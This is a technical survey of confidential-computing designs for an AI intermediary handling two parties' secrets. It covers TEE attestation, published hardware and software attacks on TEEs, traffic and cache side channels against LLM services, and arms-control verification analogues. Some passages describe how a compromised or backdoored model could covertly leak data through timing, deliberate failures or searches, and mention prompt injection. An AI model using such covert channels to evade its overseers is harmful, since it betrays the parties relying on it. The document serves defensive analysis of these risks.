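Cloudflare keeps Meta's log. Meta notes that the log is a simple list without the tree structure that some transparency logs use, so outsiders depend more on Cloudflare to keep it honestly. Entries expire after weeks or months, depending on the type of software. Meta also publishes a list of withdrawn versions every three hours, so that a server can't keep using a version with a known flaw.

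### Adding the graphics processor

Large language models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), which are outside the main processor's TEE. NVIDIA's H100 was the first GPU with its own confidential mode, but it still needs a TEE on the main processor to manage it. In Meta's system, software in that TEE obtains a signed report from the GPU and compares it with reference values from NVIDIA. If the report doesn't match, the virtual machine shuts down. Otherwise, the two processors set up an encrypted channel between them.

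*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) attributes the slowdown mainly to these encrypted transfers and to a delay each time the GPU starts a new piece of work. Calculations on the GPU itself run at normal speed.

Biderman, Narayan and Ré, in *Mind the Trust Gap*, measured the slowdown on an H100. With 4 to 16 requests at a time, which is typical of a chat service, a model with 3 billion parameters ran about 28.5% slower and one with 8 billion ran 4.6% slower. Averaged over all the batch sizes tested, a 32-billion-parameter model handled only 0.3% fewer queries per second. Larger models slow down less because they spend more time calculating. Batches of 32 or more requests had much higher overheads, and attestation added a fixed 2 to 6 seconds at the start of each chat.

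Trusted hardware should therefore add little delay when an intermediary uses a large model to read two long plans. For a 32-billion-parameter model with about 8,000 tokens of input, the added delay was under 1%, a tiny fraction of what homomorphic encryption adds.

Biderman and colleagues wanted to remove the need to trust the cloud company, but their demonstration still required that trust because it ran on Microsoft's Azure service, whose virtual-machine software was closed-source. Nobody outside Microsoft could match the measurement to code they had read.

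The H100 also leaves its own memory and the fast links between H100s unencrypted. Meta relies partly on such fast links being hard to tap and on the lack of commercial equipment for tapping them. NVIDIA's next generation encrypts both the memory and the links, but when *Confidential LLM Inference* appeared in September 2025, no cloud provider offered those chips in confidential mode.

### What outsiders can verify in each service

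In 2024, Apple announced *Private Cloud Compute*, the first of the big private AI services. Apple promises that nobody except the user can see the user's data, not even Apple's staff during processing. 9to5Mac quotes Apple's commitment to publish every production software image, including the operating system, for independent inspection. Devices will send data only to servers that can attest to running publicly listed software.

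Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres in 2026 (*Expanding Private Cloud Compute*). Google launched its own service in November 2025 (*Private AI Compute in the cloud*, 2025). Anthropic's work with Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular, is a design paper, with no running service to verify.

| Service or design | Hardware | What outsiders can check | Main limit |
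|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Apple's chips, and on Google Cloud: Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip | All program files, and live servers in a research mode | On Google Cloud, Apple phased in the full protections during a summer preview |
| Google Private AI Compute | AMD processors and Google's own AI chips | Published hashes of the server programs, and a summary of an outside audit | Inspection of the attestation evidence was only planned at launch |
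| Meta Private Processing | AMD processors and NVIDIA H100s | Program files, withdrawn versions and approved machines, plus a report on the user's own requests | Models and system prompts stay private |
| Anthropic and Pattern Labs | No fixed choice | The design, which calls for source code that all parties can audit | No deployed service described |

Apple lets outsiders inspect the most. Its devices accept only software Apple has approved, so users still depend on researchers to notice if Apple approves something harmful. For parts of the Google Cloud version that could leak user data if compromised, Apple requires attestation from at least two independent manufacturers, so an attacker who extracted one manufacturer's keys would still need the other's.

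Google's launch version leaves more of the checking to Google. The user's device checks the first server, and each server then checks the next, up to the machine running the model. Google's own systems hold the reference values used to decide which of these servers pass. Google also says its AI chips have protection "comparable to a typical TEE", but users have to rely largely on Google and its auditor for that claim.

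Meta gives program files only to researchers it considers eligible. WhatsApp users can export a report with the attestation data for their own requests and use it to check which software handled their messages.

### When the measurement misses something

The claim that the stated code is running covers only what the chip measured. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that a security review of Meta's system before launch found 28 problems, eight of them serious.

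In one case, the server loaded some settings after the chip had taken the measurement. A malicious insider at Meta could have used these settings to run extra code that copied every message, and the attestation would still have looked valid. In another case, the TEE accepted an unmeasured description of the machine's hardware from its host. An attacker could have used a false description to access protected memory, again without changing the attestation.

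The reports originally contained no nonce either, so an attacker who broke into a single TEE just once could have kept its report and keys and used them to impersonate Meta's service indefinitely, from anywhere.

Meta fully fixed 16 of the problems and partly fixed four before launch, and chose not to fix eight minor ones. Trail of Bits regards them as mistakes in building the system, not flaws in the idea of a TEE, but expects other developers to make the same ones. Two negotiators who set up an intermediary themselves would probably have less security expertise than Meta.

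Trail of Bits also says making the software fully reproducible remains difficult. Until Meta does so, outside researchers can inspect the program files but can't fully confirm how Meta built them.

### Attacks that need access to the machine

Three attacks published in 2025 placed a small device between a server's processor and its memory. Keysight's *DRAM Interposer Attacks on Confidential Computing* (2025) gives a cost of $50 to $1,000 for the devices used in the first two.

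All of them exploited how server TEEs encrypt memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that, under a given key, the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text. An observer can learn something from this repetition without breaking the encryption. Intel's older TEE for personal computers varied the encryption with every write. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) say Intel gave this up on servers to raise the limit on protected memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte.

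SGX and TDX are Intel's TEE technologies, and SEV-SNP is AMD's.

| Attack | Researchers | Protection affected | What fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | KU Leuven, Birmingham and others | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon servers, AMD SEV-SNP | Secrecy of protected memory |
| WireTap | Georgia Tech, Purdue | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon servers | Secrecy of protected memory |
| TEE.fail | Georgia Tech, Purdue and others | Intel SGX and TDX on newer Xeon servers, AMD SEV-SNP on Zen 5 | Secrecy of protected memory, and Intel's attestation |

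The most damaging attack was TEE.fail, in which Chuang and colleagues extracted attestation keys from an Intel machine that was fully up to date and officially trusted. With those keys, they could sign a report for any code on any machine, even one without a TEE. They also passed off another computer's NVIDIA attestation as their own and ran an unprotected language-model service that appeared to be protected.

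Reading one server's memory exposes the people who use that server, but a stolen attestation key can also expose people who use other servers, because the thief can impersonate a secure machine. Alice would see a valid report and send her plan to an ordinary computer that Bob controls.

Intel repeats in *TEE.fail* (2025) that its TEEs aren't meant to withstand physical attacks of this type. AMD gives the same reason in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* for not planning to fix a physical attack that the KU Leuven team and others reported. New software wouldn't be enough anyway. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't update the memory encryption in existing processors.

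How serious these attacks are depends on where the machine is. Cloud companies guard their buildings, so an outsider would have trouble reaching a server. But KU Leuven notes that maintenance staff or a government might be able to, and that Battering RAM leaves no trace. If Bob keeps the intermediary in his own office, he can open the case whenever he likes, so the TEE gives Alice little protection against him.

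Choosing a guarded data centre isn't enough, because Bob could extract a key from a chip he owns and use it to pretend his machine is in that data centre. Chuang and colleagues recommend checking that a server is in a secure location, or accepting only specific chips known to be in one. Meta publishes a list of approved machines, and Apple keeps a ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in its service. With such a list, an attacker would need a key from one of the approved chips.

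Another hardware attack, DDRop, appeared in September 2026. The Hacker News (2026) reports that it breaks the memory protection of Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP by silently preventing the server from saving some data to memory.

### Attacks by software alone

Several attacks disclosed in 2026 needed only control of the software around the TEE. The operator always has that control, so these attacks undermine the basic purpose of a TEE more directly.

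*StackWarp* (2026), an announcement from the German security research centre CISPA, describes a flaw in AMD processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5. The flaw lets an attacker interfere with a protected virtual machine without reading its memory. The launch measurement does not protect against this, because it identifies the program that started, and the interference happens afterwards.

Researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed the Fabricked attack in April. According to Tom's Hardware, it worked every time, gave a malicious host full access to protected memory on AMD's EPYC servers, and could forge attestation reports. A single attack therefore invalidated both claims that attestation is meant to support.

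Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, found another way to forge AMD's reports, on the EPYC Milan processors that introduced SEV-SNP. AMD gives each chip a different signing key for each firmware version, so that breaking into old firmware doesn't reveal the keys for newer versions. Shen and Qin extracted the secret from which the chip derives all these keys. An operator could then run old, vulnerable firmware and produce a valid report for up-to-date firmware.

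Shen and Qin's attack also weakens one of the fixes to Meta's system. Trail of Bits had found that WhatsApp trusted whatever firmware version the server reported, so Meta now checks the version against a certificate signed by AMD. On a Milan chip whose root secret has leaked, a false version would pass that check. Shen and Qin reported the first part of the attack in January and the second in April. AMD acknowledged the first part and published a security notice.

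Manufacturers can fix some software flaws, but fixes take time to reach every server. The Hacker News reports that AMD's first fixes for two more flaws in its products, Mior and Skyfall, were dated August 12, and that AMD planned to send more firmware to server makers in November and December. Customers then have to install their server maker's update. Alice and Bob should therefore decide in advance which chips and firmware versions they'll accept, and refuse to use the intermediary if a new flaw affects those chips or versions.

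Manufacturers also exclude some attacks that need only software. After researchers traced memory-access patterns in Intel's TEEs, AMD said in its response, *TDXRay*, that such side channels fall outside its own threat model.

### Does the code release only what was agreed?

If the hardware works perfectly and the measurement covers everything, the operator can't look inside and the agreed program is running. But that program can still send out more than the parties expected.

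Meta's system includes a documented example. When WhatsApp's AI model looks up current information, it writes a search query based on the user's request and the conversation. The TEE sends this query in readable form to Meta, which passes it to a search company. The model can make up to five queries per request, each up to 100 characters long. With 95 possible values for each character, five queries could carry about 3,300 bits, twice the limit for 100 tokens of free text.

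Meta discloses this, lets users see each query and turn web search off, and doesn't attach their identity to the queries. But the attestation is still valid with search turned on, because sending queries is part of what the approved software does. An intermediary with the same feature could leak part of Bob's plan through an ordinary search.

Meta says that hostile instructions in a message can't expose data to outsiders because the features don't share data with anyone else. That reasoning doesn't apply to an intermediary, whose answer must go to both Alice and Bob, even if one of them wrote the instructions.

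Checking the code doesn't show how the model will behave either. Pattern Labs and Anthropic propose an enclave program that can load many models, so experts could approve the program without examining any of them. A hash of the weights would show that the operator hadn't swapped the model, but it can't rule out a backdoor, and neither can a re-run or a zero-knowledge proof.

Keeping the weights secret makes this harder to investigate. A model's owner may want a TEE because it protects the weights from customers, but then Alice can't test the model on her own machine. When NCC Group (2025) reviewed Meta's service, it examined the choice of model, the system prompts for summaries and the models that screen the output. Users who can't see those things have to rely on the auditor's judgement.

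Alice and Bob can rely less on the model if a short program inside the TEE releases only answers from their agreed list. They can read all of the program's code and use attestation to confirm that the TEE is running that code. But the program has to control everything that leaves the TEE, including searches, logs and error messages.

The same program could enforce the query budget, but the operator might be able to reset the query count by restarting the TEE. The parties therefore need to store the count where the operator can't reset it, and have the TEE reject queries if the count is missing or out of date.

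## What leaks through timing, length and shared memory?

A program inside a TEE can check every word of an answer before releasing it, but anyone watching the network can still see the encrypted answer's size and arrival time. If either depends on the secrets, information leaks no matter how tightly the parties limited the text. An observer can measure both without access to the machine, which the physical attacks on chips require.

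### Sizes and gaps in encrypted traffic

Chat services encrypt their traffic with TLS, the standard protocol for secure websites. TLS hides the content of a message but not its length. As McDonald and Bar Or explain in *Whisper Leak* (2025), an encrypted message is as long as the original plus a small constant. In the millionaires' example, "first" has five letters and "second" has six, so an eavesdropper could tell the two answers apart without decrypting anything. Adding one byte of padding to "first" would make the two messages the same length and fix this.

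Most services stream answers, sending each token as soon as the model produces it. An eavesdropper therefore sees a series of message sizes and the times between messages. Longer answers give away more because they produce a longer series.

*What Was Your Prompt?* (Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, 2024) used the sizes of encrypted packets to work out the length of each token in an assistant's reply, then trained language models to guess the text from those lengths. Many texts can share the same lengths. By the paper's count, nearly 800,000 pairs of one four-letter and one five-letter noun would fit "She has a ____ and a ____". But assistants reuse stock phrases, especially at the start of a reply, which narrows the choice.

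In a test on 10,000 GPT-4 replies, the reconstructed opening was very close to the original in 29% of cases and had the right topic in 55%. Reconstructions of whole replies had the right topic in 38% of cases. On real traffic from OpenAI and Microsoft services, the success rate for openings ranged from 18% to 53% and was lowest for a service that sent tokens in pairs. Cloudflare, one of the affected companies, responded by adding text of random length to each streamed token.

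Whisper Leak is an attack designed only to identify a conversation's topic. McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft sent 28 models 100 versions of a question asking whether money laundering is legal, mixed with about 11,700 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers to recognise the money-laundering conversations from packet sizes and timing. Each classifier's score reflected the share of these conversations it found and the share of its alarms that were correct, with 100% being perfect. For 17 of the models, the best score was above 97%. Conversations with Google's Gemini and Amazon's Nova models were harder to identify, with scores of 71% to 84%.

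An eavesdropper looking for a rare topic also needs very few false alarms. McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to a case with one target conversation for every 10,000 others. They calculated that, for the same 17 models, an eavesdropper could find a fifth of the target conversations with no false alarms.

The projection goes beyond what the data support. Even if none of the 11,700 unrelated questions had set off an alarm, the true rate could still be as high as 2.6 false alarms per 10,000 conversations, with 95% confidence. At that rate, more than nine in ten alarms would be false. McDonald and Bar Or also recommend interpreting the projection conservatively, though they found that classifiers improved with more training data.

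The researchers began notifying providers of the leak in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI fixed it in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while some other providers declined or never replied. OpenAI and Microsoft now add random text to each streamed message. Security Affairs' *AI chat privacy at risk* reports that this reduced the risk on Microsoft's Azure service enough that the attack is no longer practical. iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* reports no sign that anyone had used the attack outside the research.

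Random text reduced the classifier's score on one Azure model from 97.5% to only 92.9%, so the leak remains. But a score of about 93% isn't much use for finding a rare topic. In the original tests, on a model with roughly that score, an eavesdropper trying to catch one in ten target conversations had a projected precision of 2.3%, so about 98% of alarms would have been false.

Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues tested for leaks of more kinds of information in a September 2026 follow-up, *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*. They recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten small open-weight models. A classifier identified the model with 97.7% accuracy and the prompt's category, out of six, with 76.7% accuracy, against 17% by chance. When several AI agents worked together, it identified which of ten kinds of task they were doing, such as contract analysis, with up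 to 90.7% accuracy. A real eavesdropper would have a harder job, because the classifier always chose from a known list.

### Speculative decoding

Some leaks come from techniques that make models faster. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks all the guesses at once. The large model keeps the guesses before the first wrong one and outputs them together, so predictable text comes out faster than surprising text.

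Carlini and Nasr (2024), in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, found that the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo answered easy questions twice as fast as hard ones. GPT-4 had shown no such difference in June 2023. They watched encrypted traffic from the ChatGPT website and could tell, about 80% of the time, whether a user was asking about medicine or programming.

Carlini and Nasr could tell two specific prompts to Claude 3 Opus apart with 100% accuracy. Anthropic's servers sometimes put several tokens in one packet, which at first limited the attack's accuracy to 60%, but the researchers used the size of each packet to work out how many tokens it held and corrected for this.

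Another of their tests is closer to an intermediary's situation. An open model had a secret number in its prompt, and the attacker could add yes-or-no questions but couldn't see the answers. For the most revealing question, the small model always guessed "no", so the reply took longer when the large model's answer was "yes". About 97% of the time, the attacker could tell from the timing whether a guess at the number's first digit was correct.

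Carlini and Nasr told OpenAI about the problem in January 2024 and Anthropic in April. Their attack on GPT-3.5 stopped working after about a month, apparently because OpenAI had changed how it ran the model. The attack on Claude kept working throughout the month they tested it.

Speculative decoding also affects packet sizes, because correct guesses put more tokens in a packet. Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024), in *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, used this to identify which of 50 medical questions a user had asked. When the model chose its words with little randomness, they were right 78% to 100% of the time, depending on the version of speculative decoding. With more randomness, the range was 24% to almost 100%, compared with 2% by chance. When they practised only on similar questions, their accuracy was 20% to 40%.

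One version of speculative decoding takes its guesses from a store of existing text, and Wei and colleagues found that a malicious user could extract that text at more than 25 tokens a second. An intermediary should therefore never build such a store from the parties' documents. Turning speculative decoding off removes both leaks but also loses a speedup that is typically two to five times.

Services that want to keep streaming can choose from several remedies:

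| Remedy | Effect in tests | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Adding random padding (Wei and colleagues) | Reduced accuracy by 70% | Packet contents up to 8.7 times larger |
| Padding every packet to one size (Wei and colleagues) | Reduced accuracy by 98% | Packet contents 230 times larger |
| Sending five tokens at a time (McDonald and Bar Or) | Score fell from 98.2% to 94.8% on a model that resisted the remedy, and by more on most others | Text appears in bursts |
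| Adding dummy packets (McDonald and Bar Or) | Score fell from 98.1% to 93.3% on the same model | 2 to 3 times the traffic |
| Sending a token every 10 milliseconds (Carlini and Nasr) | Removes the timing signal | 50% to 300% more traffic |
| Sending a token every 80 milliseconds (Carlini and Nasr) | Removes the timing signal | Under 10% more traffic, and 4 to 13 milliseconds' delay per token |

An AI intermediary can avoid most of these drawbacks because it doesn't need to stream its replies. Weiss and colleagues recommend sending the complete reply at once, which chat services avoid because users dislike waiting. A 100-token explanation is about 400 characters long, so padding every reply to 1,000 characters would add very little data. The parties should also pad the documents they upload, because an eavesdropper can see their sizes too.

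### Caches shared between users

A model must process the whole prompt before it answers. *CacheProbe* (2026) describes how providers save time by caching the intermediate results. If a later prompt starts with the same text, the server reuses those results and replies sooner. When users share a cache, a fast reply can reveal that somebody else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning. The attacker needs a guess to test, such as a likely opening for Alice's business plan.

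Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. They detected caching at eight, seven of which shared a cache between all their users. OpenAI was one of the seven, although the sharing affected a model that converts text into numbers for uses such as search, not the chat model they tested. After the researchers reported the problem, at least five providers made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations.

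The remedy is to give each user a separate cache. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) does this by tying each cache entry to the user who created it, so no other user's prompt can match it.

But Sun and Xiao (2026) point out in *Where the Savings Go* that a provider can usually tell users apart only by their accounts. An intermediary that runs on a commercial model might send both Alice's and Bob's documents through its own account, so a separate cache for each account wouldn't protect them from each other. Cached text can also last from about five minutes to a day, long enough for Bob to test his guesses in a later session. Sun and Xiao recommend that whoever knows which people trust one another should supply a separate key for each such group. An intermediary would then need a new key for every session.

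Other defences keep the shared cache and try to hide the faster replies. Sun and Xiao show that this is difficult because when the server skips work for one request, every request waiting behind it also finishes sooner, so delaying only that request's reply doesn't help. In their tests, a single attempt was almost always enough to tell whether a text of at least 256 tokens was in the cache, even when the server was running at half capacity. They tested their own servers, not a commercial service.

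Random delays would have to average between 0.15 and 4.9 seconds per reply to hide most of the signal. *Mirage* (2026) instead adjusts when users receive replies, but it lets the first few queries about a sensitive text through at full speed, and Sun and Xiao's attack needs only one query.

They also prove a general limit: if users can benefit from text that others have cached, they can also learn something about that text. If nothing leaks, only the provider benefits. Separate caches give up the time users save by sharing, which on Sun and Xiao's hardware was about 68 milliseconds for a shared text of 1,024 tokens and 300 milliseconds for 4,096. An intermediary would lose very little by separating caches, since nobody else should be sending the same text as Alice's secret plan.

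### When a one-bit answer carries more than one bit

The log₂ N limit counts every result that the recipient can distinguish, including results that differ only in when they arrive. If S is the secrets, Y the answer and T its delay, the total leakage is

I(S; Y, T) = I(S; Y) + I(S; T | Y)

Limiting the answer to "A" or "B" keeps the first term to at most 1 bit but does nothing about the second.

The second term can be much larger. *Time Will Tell* (2024) shows that the total response time reveals how many tokens a model has written. This leak comes from writing one token at a time, so it's harder to remove than a leak from an optional speed-up. Suppose the model writes between 1 and 4,096 tokens of hidden reasoning before giving its verdict. If Bob could measure the delay precisely enough to count them, the delay could carry 12 bits, and the "one-bit" answer could carry 13 in total. Network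 noise would reduce this, but a compromised model could still leak information by choosing among a few widely spaced delays.

Even an honest model might take longer to process a plan that mentions a complicated lawsuit. Duddu and He's system uses a fixed number of tokens, but this removes only part of the variation, because speculative decoding could still make some tokens arrive sooner than others.

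A more complete remedy is to fix the release time before the documents arrive. For example, the software could hold every answer until 60 seconds after the request, so that a verdict reached in 5 seconds arrives at the same time as one reached in 50. But every answer then takes as long as the slowest run the parties allow.

This works only if failures look the same too. If the software reports a crash immediately, Bob learns how far the model got before it failed. If it has one error message for a refusal and another for running out of time, Bob learns which one happened. The software therefore has to send the same message for every failure, padded to the same size as an answer, at the usual release time. The bill and any usage record mustn't vary either.

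Even then, a failure counts as a third possible result, so the limit is above 1 bit. If only the plan with the lawsuit takes more than 60 seconds, the failure message reveals the lawsuit. A longer wait would make accidental failures rarer, but a compromised model could still fail on purpose. To restore the 1-bit limit, the software would have to replace every failure with "A" or "B", perhaps by tossing a coin, and the parties would have to accept that some verdicts are meaningless.

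Sun and Xiao prove that a fixed schedule can hide cached text completely only if the server finishes every step on time, handles errors on the same schedule and releases results at exactly the scheduled time. That precision is hard to achieve. In a small test, they gave each step 2% more time than it should have needed, and an observer could still often tell whether the server had skipped work, because the processor ran faster after sitting idle. A 5% margin hid the difference in that test but not in a repeat, where release times varied by about 10 microseconds. An observer across the internet would struggle to detect so small a difference in a single answer, but software on the same machine might detect it, which is one reason to use separate hardware that re-times outgoing signals.

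## What if the parties trust no common machine?

Trusted hardware requires both parties to trust whoever made the chip, and rival governments may not trust any chip maker. Cryptography would avoid this, but it is still far too slow for long documents. Nuclear weapons experts have worked on a similar problem since the late 1980s. They want one country to be able to prove to another that an object is a real warhead without revealing its design.

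### Warheads behind an information barrier

A warhead's radiation reveals its materials and how they fit together. An information barrier is a device that measures this radiation, analyses it internally and displays only a pass or a fail. The display limits the inspector to one bit per measurement, just as a one-word verdict from an AI intermediary would.

*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) explains why it is difficult for both sides to trust the same device. The host, who owns the warhead, needs to know that the device has no hidden channel that could leak the design. The inspector needs to know that the host hasn't rigged it to pass a fake. The inspector would like to take the device apart afterwards, but the host is unlikely to allow that once the device has measured a secret object.

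Yan and Glaser review the main attempts in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*. Brookhaven National Laboratory proposed an early barrier in 1988. In 2000, American experts showed Russian officials one that confirmed six properties of plutonium on a yes/no display. A Russian-built system, demonstrated at Sarov in 2009, checked whether plutonium was present, whether its mass exceeded 2 kilograms, and whether its mix of isotopes was right. Britain and Norway built a barrier together, and China built its own. But Kütt and Glaser concluded in 2019 that after thirty years, no system had satisfied both a host and an inspector.

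They chose a computer too old to have been sabotaged for this purpose. They built their barrier with an Apple IIe from the early 1980s, whose processor has about 4,200 transistors. The barrier sorts the radiation into 12 energy ranges, compares the counts with those from a reference object, and can detect subtle differences in two to three minutes. They tested it on laboratory radiation sources in a mock-up, not on a warhead.

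In *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) removed digital electronics from the measurement. Their circuit has about 500 parts, each large enough to X-ray or test separately, and the raw signal reaches only 15 of them. The circuit counts the neutrons that pass through an object during two short time windows. Uranium-235 absorbs many neutrons in one window and few in the other. The ratio of the two counts was 0.37 for highly enriched uranium and 0.48 for depleted uranium, a difference far too large to be chance. Because the ratio could reveal something about a warhead, they disguised it by putting a uranium foil of undisclosed thickness in the beam.

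Kowitt and colleagues acknowledge that someone could still tamper with a part before delivery. They used simple pieces of uranium and haven't yet tested whether the circuit would catch a fake with the wrong shape. They also note that no state has tried to confirm, under an arms control agreement, that another has dismantled its nuclear weapons.

### Comparing secrets without recording them

Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014), in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, proposed a way to avoid recording the secret in the first place. With two colleagues, they explained the idea using marbles in a workshop paper, published in INMM's *Information Analysis Technologies, Techniques and Methods for Safeguards, Nonproliferation and Arms Control* (2014). Alice has two cups of marbles and wants to prove to Bob that they hold the same number, X, without telling him what X is:

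1. Alice secretly puts 100 − X marbles into each of two buckets.
2. Bob decides which cup to empty into which bucket.
3. Bob counts the marbles in each bucket and should find 100 in both.

Bob learns nothing about X, because he would count 100 whatever X was. If the cups differ, Alice can prepare a matching bucket for each, but Bob has a 50% chance of pairing them wrongly and catching her. If she cheats in five rounds, he will catch her about 97% of the time.

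To verify a warhead, the host loads neutron detectors with the negative of the image that a genuine warhead would produce. The inspector chooses which detectors to use with which object. A genuine warhead brings every detector to the same agreed count, N.

The random variation in the neutron counts doesn't reveal the warhead's contribution either. The counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, and the sum of two independent Poisson counts is also Poisson. If the warhead contributes n neutrons on average and the host has loaded N − n on average, the total has a mean and variance of N, whatever n is.

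Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, tested the method on patterns of aluminium and steel cubes, using seven detectors that form visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. The method confirmed that an identical pattern matched the reference without revealing the pattern, and could detect significantly different ones. They tested only one direction and one neutron energy. They calculated that with ten objects and a test that misses one mismatch in ten, a cheating host could escape detection 19% of the time, though repeating the test would lower this.

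Zero knowledge is guaranteed only if the host follows the protocol and nothing goes wrong. *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, a review from Sandia National Laboratories by Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, points out that even one failed measurement can reveal part of the host's negative image. If the neutron source never came on, the inspector would see all of it. A slight misalignment could also leak the design gradually, over many measurements that each looked like a pass. The inspector also needs at least one warhead already known to be genuine, because a set of empty containers would match each other too.

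This method can show that two objects match, but it can't judge which of two business plans is riskier. A language model has to read the plans to do that. Designs for AI are therefore more like the information barrier, but they don't rely on a single device.

### Three computer systems in one room

Cankaya describes one such design in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit. The design is for two rival states that have agreed on rules for AI. One state, the prover, runs a data centre, and the other, the verifier, wants to check that the prover is following the rules. Cankaya assumes that the prover wants to break the rules in secret and that the verifier wants to steal the prover's models and data.

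Devices called taps on the data centre's network cables hash the traffic and send only the hashes to the verifier, while the prover keeps the data. The verifier can later pick hashes at random and require the prover to submit the corresponding data for inspection. If the prover has altered the data, its hash won't match the one the verifier holds. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes a similar scheme for warhead records. A country would commit to the records in advance and open selected ones when challenged.

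Random samples can catch a prover who cheats regularly. If a share p of the records breaks the rules, the chance that n checks find at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

After 3,000 checks without a problem, the verifier can be 95% confident that p is below 0.1%. But a single answer can leak a secret, so an AI intermediary would have to answer every question under the conditions that Cankaya reserves for inspections.

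Those inspections take place in an isolated room inside the prover's data centre:

1. The verifier sends in the hashes it wants to check over a one-way link.
2. The prover supplies the matching data, which goes to at least three computer systems. The prover trusts one, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the third. They come from different suppliers and run different software.
3. Each system checks the data against the hashes, re-runs the recorded computation and applies the agreed rules.
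4. The systems compare their verdicts. If they disagree, nothing leaves the room.
5. If they agree, both sides receive the same verdict.

Re-running a large model requires fast AI chips, which are too complex for either side to inspect fully. Each system can therefore pair these chips with a small computer that its owner trusts. The small computer gives the chips the inputs but not the prover's claimed result, so compromised chips can't copy it. The prover also has to record details such as the batch size, because honest re-runs can otherwise differ.

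The only equipment that both parties have to trust is simple enough for both to inspect. On the one-way link, the sending device has a laser but no receiver, and the receiving device has no laser. A component between them blocks light in the reverse direction, and the prover monitors the link for any signal going the wrong way.

Fibre splitters send identical copies of a signal down two optical fibres. In the simplest kind, the glass cores of the fibres touch, and an inspector can check the cores under a microscope. Splitters on the outgoing link give the prover a copy of everything the verifier receives. The prover can then compare that copy with its own calculation and detect any extra data.

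But even a correct verdict could carry hidden information in its timing or in small changes to the light. The prover therefore converts the outgoing light into an electrical signal, then into new light, and sends it in batches or at random times. Another splitter returns a copy of the new signal to the verifier's system, which compares it with the original to check that the prover hasn't changed the verdict. The network taps don't send timestamps, because the last few digits could carry a message that the prover couldn't check.

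This protects against a rogue computer better than a single TEE does, provided the three systems don't share a flaw. Like any honest re-run, it doesn't protect against a backdoor in the agreed model. Cankaya also suggests that AI agents could inspect the data, but says they would need to resist prompt injection.

### What a deliberate fault can reveal

The comparison lets each system block a verdict, and a system could use this to send a signal. Suppose the verifier's computer reads the prover's data and finds a secret project. It could deliberately return a wrong verdict. The comparison would fail and nothing would leave the room, but the verifier could infer from the missing verdict that the project exists.

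Cankaya counts each deliberate fault as one bit of leakage and proposes a fault budget, an agreed rate above which faults raise suspicion. A machine that nobody has tampered with can also fail, and a mismatch doesn't show whether the cause was sabotage, a software error or a bit flipped by a cosmic ray. The parties' agreement will soon collapse if they treat every fault as an attack, but excusing every fault lets an attacker pass off sabotage as a malfunction.

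One bit per fault may be an underestimate. If the budget allowed one fault in 3,000 inspections, the verifier's computer could choose which inspection to spoil, or spoil none. That gives 3,001 possible patterns, so a single fault could carry up to 11.6 bits.

Cankaya thinks this room needs much stricter protection than the rest of the data centre. For the main servers, the draft aims to keep covert channels below kilobits per second, which could make secret AI work impractical. But inside the room, the verifier controls programmable machines that process model weights and customer data, so "even single-digit bits of leakage can be consequential". Schroeder de Witt similarly argues that a strategic sender will pick the most damaging fact. The room could be as small as three server racks, so Cankaya hopes that extreme precautions will be practical. The draft does not specify what fault budget,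 if any, would be acceptable.

### What exists and what is still a design

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper led by the research organisation RAND, is one of two reports from July 2025 that examined the same problem more broadly. It describes six ways to check compliance. Three use technology: security features in AI chips, network taps, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical obstacle they identified, but they expect cheaters could get around the technical checks until there is substantial progress. They say that small, jointly secured computing clusters, among other things, still need to be built.

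*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues), an Oxford-led report, proposes that the parties jointly build and guard a neutral data centre that would process both sides' secrets without giving either side access to them. This suits an AI intermediary better than Cankaya's room, which is on one party's premises. Cankaya prefers that location because the prover's secrets never have to leave the building, even in encrypted form. With an intermediary, at least one party's secrets have to travel anyway.

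Harack and colleagues propose two ways to produce the commitments to be checked in the neutral data centre. One uses the confidential-computing features of existing chips, so it requires trusting the hardware in the same way a TEE does. The other uses new network devices, as Cankaya's design does. Harack and colleagues think states can't yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but could within a few years if they made a serious effort.

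Cankaya's draft also lists the closest existing work for several parts of the design:

| Part | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Network taps | Commercial products, including 60 devices monitoring a stock exchange's network in Frankfurt | Tests of a version that can withstand a hostile state |
| Filters that remove hidden signals from network traffic | A research prototype on a programmable switch | A version with its logic fixed in hardware |
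| Releasing output only after a check | A simulation and a prototype with one trusted checker | Cross-checks between rivals' machines |
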